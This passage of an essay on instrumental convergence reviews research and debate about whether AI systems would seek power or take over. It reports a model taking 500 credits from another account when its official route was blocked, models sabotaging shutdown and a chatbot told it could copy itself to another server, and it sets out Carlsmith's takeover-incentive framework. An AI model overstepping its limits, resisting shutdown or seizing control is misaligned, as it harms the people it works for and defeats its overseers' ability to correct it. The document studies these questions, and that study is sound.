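When the official route to covering a budget shortfall was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another account and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The useless shortcut, like the collapsed currencies, is a case of behaviour following usefulness. The comparison is limited because the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions. When the shortcut was forbidden but was the only thing that would work, the models still didn't take it in 173 of 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't confirm instrumental convergence, since an action can be useful for one task without being useful for a wide range of final goals. They also found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

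They designed the tasks partly to avoid a dispute over earlier shutdown tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged a shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that ambiguous instructions explained much of this, so the models may have resisted shutdown because their instructions seemed to require finishing the problems. There is a similar argument about a test described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email that gave this goal as the company's reason for shutting it down and described how it could copy itself to another server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But the researchers had supplied the goal, the threat and the escape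 route, which left little for the model to work out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that substantially more empirical evidence is needed to support fears of catastrophe.

Even a perfectly designed test of a language model would face Garfinkel's problem again. These models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that try to survive and gain advantage. A model might resist shutdown because it inferred that survival serves its goal, or because characters in its position usually do. If evolution gave people their drive for power, models could pick up a version of it from the text, so power-seeking in a model would be fairly likely even if the thesis were false. This also makes Zador and LeCun's argument less reassuring, since AI systems learn from the writing of an evolved species even though they didn't evolve themselves.

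Further training may weaken the human influence. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that imitation gave language models broadly human-like goals, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards results, could make those goals less human-like. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through this kind of training. They gave it the same 76 prompts at 16 stages, and another model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The judge found such reasoning in 25% of answers after training on example answers, 38% after training on preferences between answers, 46% early in reinforcement learning, and 11.8% by the end.

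The rate ended below where it started, which suggests that rewarding results does not always make models more inclined to seek power. The early peak is the least certain part of the result, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at that stage, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding, where avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources would rarely help. A fairer test of Carlsmith's thesis would reward success at long tasks in which extra resources did help, and compare models that developers had penalised for taking those resources with models they had not penalised.

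## From wanting money to seizing control

Most people who want money want a limited amount and accept limits on how they get it. The argument for catastrophe, however, depends on AI systems that would take power from humanity as a whole. Several critics of the report have focused on this gap, and Carlsmith conceded part of their case in 2024.

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad raised the problem in blog posts about the report in 2023. More power would put "humans, superhumans, toddlers, and toads" in a better position to achieve their goals, he wrote, so it is close to trivial that power is useful. It doesn't follow that a toad is disposed to disempower humanity. He complained that Carlsmith had mostly argued for the trivial claim. In *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad turned to mathematical arguments for power-seeking, and in his 2026 paper he distinguishes three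 claims:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

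Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, as Goal Realization implies, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, as Goal Pursuit implies. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great deal of money. Very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail, but Thorstad thinks most would also find world domination "rather unappealing".

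Carlsmith's remark at Harvard that humans like money therefore supports the first two claims but gives almost no support to the third. The bank example shows that an agent with several goals can pursue money without using every available means. It doesn't refute Goal Pursuit, since someone who would never rob a bank may still work hard for a raise.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is arguably a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. It concerns a wide range of agents, whereas his fourth premise is only that some deployed systems will seek power with high impact. A catastrophe also doesn't require any single system to aim at one. Humans took most of the chimpanzees' habitat because they wanted timber and farmland, and hardly any of them were trying to disempower chimpanzees. Carlsmith similarly notes in a 2024 footnote that many people who seek power want only somewhat more freedom or resources. So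 moderate wants can add up to a disaster for a weaker party. But the people who cleared the forests gave chimpanzees' interests very little weight, and Thorstad asks why AI systems would care so little about ours.

### The billionaire and the company

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), distinguishes the first two claims with a different human example. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, a philosopher, achieve various ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives as well as its usefulness. Gallow thinks people conflate the two claims when they say that a superintelligent system "will be incentivised" to acquire something. This could mean that the system would benefit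 from having it, which is easy to show, or that trying to get it would be rational, which is the claim needed to predict behaviour.

Carlsmith used these same facts to defend his thesis when he observed that few people would devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company. Gallow and Carlsmith agree that most people could use a billion dollars and that most are right not to chase it. Carlsmith concludes that people would seek more power if it were easier to get, and he expects it to be easier for advanced AI. Gallow concludes that nobody can predict whether an agent will pursue something just from knowing that it is useful.

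Gallow objects to the suggestion that costs will fall for a superintelligent system. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so predicting low costs means assuming something about the system's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. This is true of some costs, since how much an agent minds breaking the law or missing an evening with friends depends on what it cares about. But the probability of failure and the number of hours a task takes don't depend on that. A system that could make a billion dollars in an afternoon with little chance of failure would have neither of Gallow's reasons for not trying.

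Gallow also tests the thesis formally, by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asking which choices it would make more often than by chance. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first. The published version, *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), keeps the billionaire example and concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

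### Ordinary corruption

Jason Crawford (2023), in an essay on the Roots of Progress blog that Carlsmith later cited as related criticism, considers how people usually misbehave. Someone who acts on another person's behalf often has different interests, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Crawford points out that such problems are everywhere, and that they usually involve a politician who accepts a bribe, a doctor who orders a needless procedure, a lawyer who inflates a bill or a scientist who invents data, "not anyone taking over the world". He expects sufficiently intelligent AI systems to show some of the same flaws, including gaming the rules and deceiving others for advantage, but he thinks the leap from there to world conquest rests on a thought experiment.

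Crawford's examples are more useful than Carlsmith's invented contractor Bob because such people exist. They are evidence for a version of Goal Pursuit that includes breaking rules and harming others, not just earning a salary. But they are weak evidence about how far an agent would go if it could, because a lawyer who pads an invoice has no opportunity to take over the world. The size of the offence may reflect what the lawyer can get away with, what the lawyer wants, or both.

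Crawford also reads the hide-and-seek experiment differently from Carlsmith. He points out that the hiders sought control of the ramps only once their opponents had forced them to. He concedes that a more intelligent agent might plan many steps ahead, in which case the hiders' behaviour would be poor evidence that advanced systems will also wait until they are forced. He thinks an innocuous goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise, as when a system uses up a star to make it slightly more certain that a button stays pressed. He argues that people have no economic reason to build such a system because its return on investment would be terrible.

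### Carlsmith's revised argument

In July 2024 Carlsmith set out a more detailed account of when an AI system would try to take over the world, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. The system must be able to plan and to carry its plans through. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. Even then, it will attempt a takeover only if its incentives favour one, and Carlsmith divides these incentives into five factors:

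- how satisfied the system would be with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it would value having taken over
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, which he calls inhibition
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it would dislike having tried and failed

His example of inhibition, which is very close to Thorstad's, is someone who would like the money in a bank but won't steal it.

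These factors can be combined in an inequality. Let *S* be the value of a successful takeover after subtracting for inhibition, *F* the value of a failed one, *B* the value of the best alternative, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile when *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*. If success is better than failure, this means *p* must exceed (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). The values below are invented, and *F* is zero in every row.

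| Agent (invented numbers) | Best alternative | Successful takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied and ambitious | 20 | 100 | Over 20% |
| Content, but would like slightly more | 90 | 92 | Over 98% |
| Finds ruling unappealing | 90 | 40 | No chance is high enough |

The last two agents behave identically in ordinary life, because nobody has close to a 98% chance of taking over the world. Their behaviour would differ only if one of them became vastly more capable. The content agent would then try to take over, while the agent that finds ruling unappealing still wouldn't. Thorstad may be right that most people are of the latter kind, but their ordinary behaviour can't show it.

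Bostrom once imagined an AI system that is given the task of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has succeeded. If the system were already 99.5% sure that the paperclip existed, and a successful takeover would make it certain, the takeover would need a better than 99.5% chance of success to be worthwhile. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% risk of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make the plan look less appealing. He finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows how little downside Bostrom assumed a takeover would have.

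Carlsmith then restates the classic argument to make this assumption explicit. In his version, some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by a very wide variety of methods. Most systems that care about outcomes over a long enough period will see at least some benefit in taking over. With so many methods available, a system can find one that its inhibitions don't cover, much as a person who would never rob a bank might use a tax loophole. The prospect of failure won't deter it either, because success is nearly certain.

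Carlsmith sees gaps in this argument even if takeover is easy. A person might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but if the only way to get it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons, they would rule a wasteland. Someone who cares about spending the week with their family and about making one paperclip would probably stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip, rather than leave for a month to hack and build infrastructure. One can always reply that a sufficiently powerful system could take the kingdom intact, or conquer the world without giving up time with family, but Carlsmith notes that each such reply assumes still greater powers.

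A commenter on the post claimed that the 2021 report had not discussed the costs and benefits an AI system would weigh, and quoted Gallow, Thorstad and others who had already raised the issue. Carlsmith replied that it had, quoting the report's section on controlling a system's circumstances, which includes the example of Bob, and its remarks about the company and the check. The commenter withdrew the claim and apologised for mischaracterising the report.

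Carlsmith nevertheless acknowledged that the discussion of instrumental convergence was "one of the weakest parts" of the report. He still considers the thesis reasonable, but it concerns what a system would do on some possible input. To predict what the system will do on the inputs it actually receives, one has to consider its objectives, capabilities and circumstances together. Unless a system could take over very easily by many methods, he no longer sees "a very clean argument" for expecting problematic power-seeking. Instead, he sees a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

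This concession makes human money-seeking less important to the argument, because an ordinary person who wants a raise, or even a billion dollars, is far from meeting the conditions under which Carlsmith now thinks the argument works well.

### Near-absolute power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney derives a similar condition mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. An agent's power in Tarsney's model is the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value given its goals, which are drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of preferences except indifference to everything.

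Tarsney proves that if one option leaves open everything another does and something more, an agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, though he says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

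So power is a convergent goal in at least one sense. But in practice, one option rarely offers all the possibilities of another. Someone who spends twenty years becoming a billionaire gains many possibilities but gives up whatever else they could have done in those years. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which of the two an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

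His proof relies on a choice between two kinds of influence. For example, with four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
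| Easy to please (three good outcomes, one bad) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, three bad) | 33% | 50% |

An easy-to-please agent wants protection from disaster, while a hard-to-please agent wants the best chance of getting the one thing it values. Predicting which kind of influence an agent would seek therefore requires knowing something about its goals. People differ in this way too. A secure pension and a seat in parliament are both forms of power, but they suit people who want different things.

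Absolute power avoids the problem because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty still has every possibility that another option would offer. Power that falls slightly short of absolute is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of such power, unless their alternatives are very desirable or the attempt would have serious downsides. It may predict relatively little about systems in a world like ours today, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking power often means giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life".

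In this model, no agent can find absolute power unappealing, because its holder could always arrange whatever outcome would have happened anyway. The people Thorstad describes must object to something the model leaves out, such as the responsibility, the methods, or the fact of ruling over others. Real people do have such objections. In the six-country experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, almost a fifth of participants paid to avoid deciding for strangers. Tarsney accepts that an AI system might be averse to seeking power, so nobody could be certain that it would seek it. But he suggests that, if we know nothing about a system's preferences, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so there could still be a tendency towards power on balance.

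One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. An agent's search for power threatens everyone else's power only when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which makes power at least partly a contest.

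### Whether human restraint would carry over

No human has come close to absolute power in Tarsney's sense. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who could turn on them, and they can't bring about most outcomes they might like. Dictators are also unrepresentative, since people who dislike power rarely end up with so much of it. The many rulers who clung to office are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary person would do in their place.

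Matthew Barnett, another critic Carlsmith cites, appeals to human history in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He argues that if living among powerful agents with different values gave people reason to take over violently, history would contain far more attempts than it does. War is wasteful and risky, he argues, and an AI system that wanted paperclips could earn money lawfully and buy them. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith's assumption of easy takeover removes this waste and risk. Barnett answered that an easy takeover isn't necessarily rational, because its benefits relative to compromise may shrink along with the waste and risk.

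Barnett is right that ease alone doesn't determine whether an agent would seize control, since the agent may find ruling unappealing. But most of the peace he points to is between parties that can hurt each other. Where one side has had an overwhelming military advantage, as in many colonial conquests, trade and compromise have often failed to protect the weaker side. States and companies carried out those conquests, rather than lone individuals, and they fell far short of absolute power, but the conquests come closer to Carlsmith's condition than anything in ordinary working life. Carlsmith remarks that human power-seeking seems dangerous enough even when ethics and incentives restrain it.

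Whether an AI system would share human restraint depends on the reason for that restraint. The time and risk involved keep Gallow from pursuing a billion dollars, and both would shrink for a much more capable agent. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his values, so greater ability wouldn't automatically change his mind. His example is therefore more reassuring, but only if AI systems have similar values, and Carlsmith's third premise concerns the difficulty of giving them such values.

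Thorstad argues that a system's values would have to be badly wrong before it sought to disempower humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He also objects to treating good values as a lucky draw from all possible ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are any number of possible preferences that rank robbery, blackmail or murder higher, but that doesn't make it likely that he could easily have ended up with one of them, because his upbringing and capacity to learn did much to shape his values. Carlsmith credits Garfinkel with a similar objection: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect that a car from a factory won't work.

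Thorstad looked for evidence that AI systems can learn in a comparable way by asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and wanted only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a monstrous plan, even with a badly specified goal. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, because understanding a moral rule doesn't guarantee caring about it, just as a sociopath can explain why robbery is wrong. Carlsmith thinks that fairly imprecise training against deception and harm might be enough for systems with only a few routes to power. He considers it "a notably open empirical question" whether developers can shape a system's motives reliably enough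 in general.
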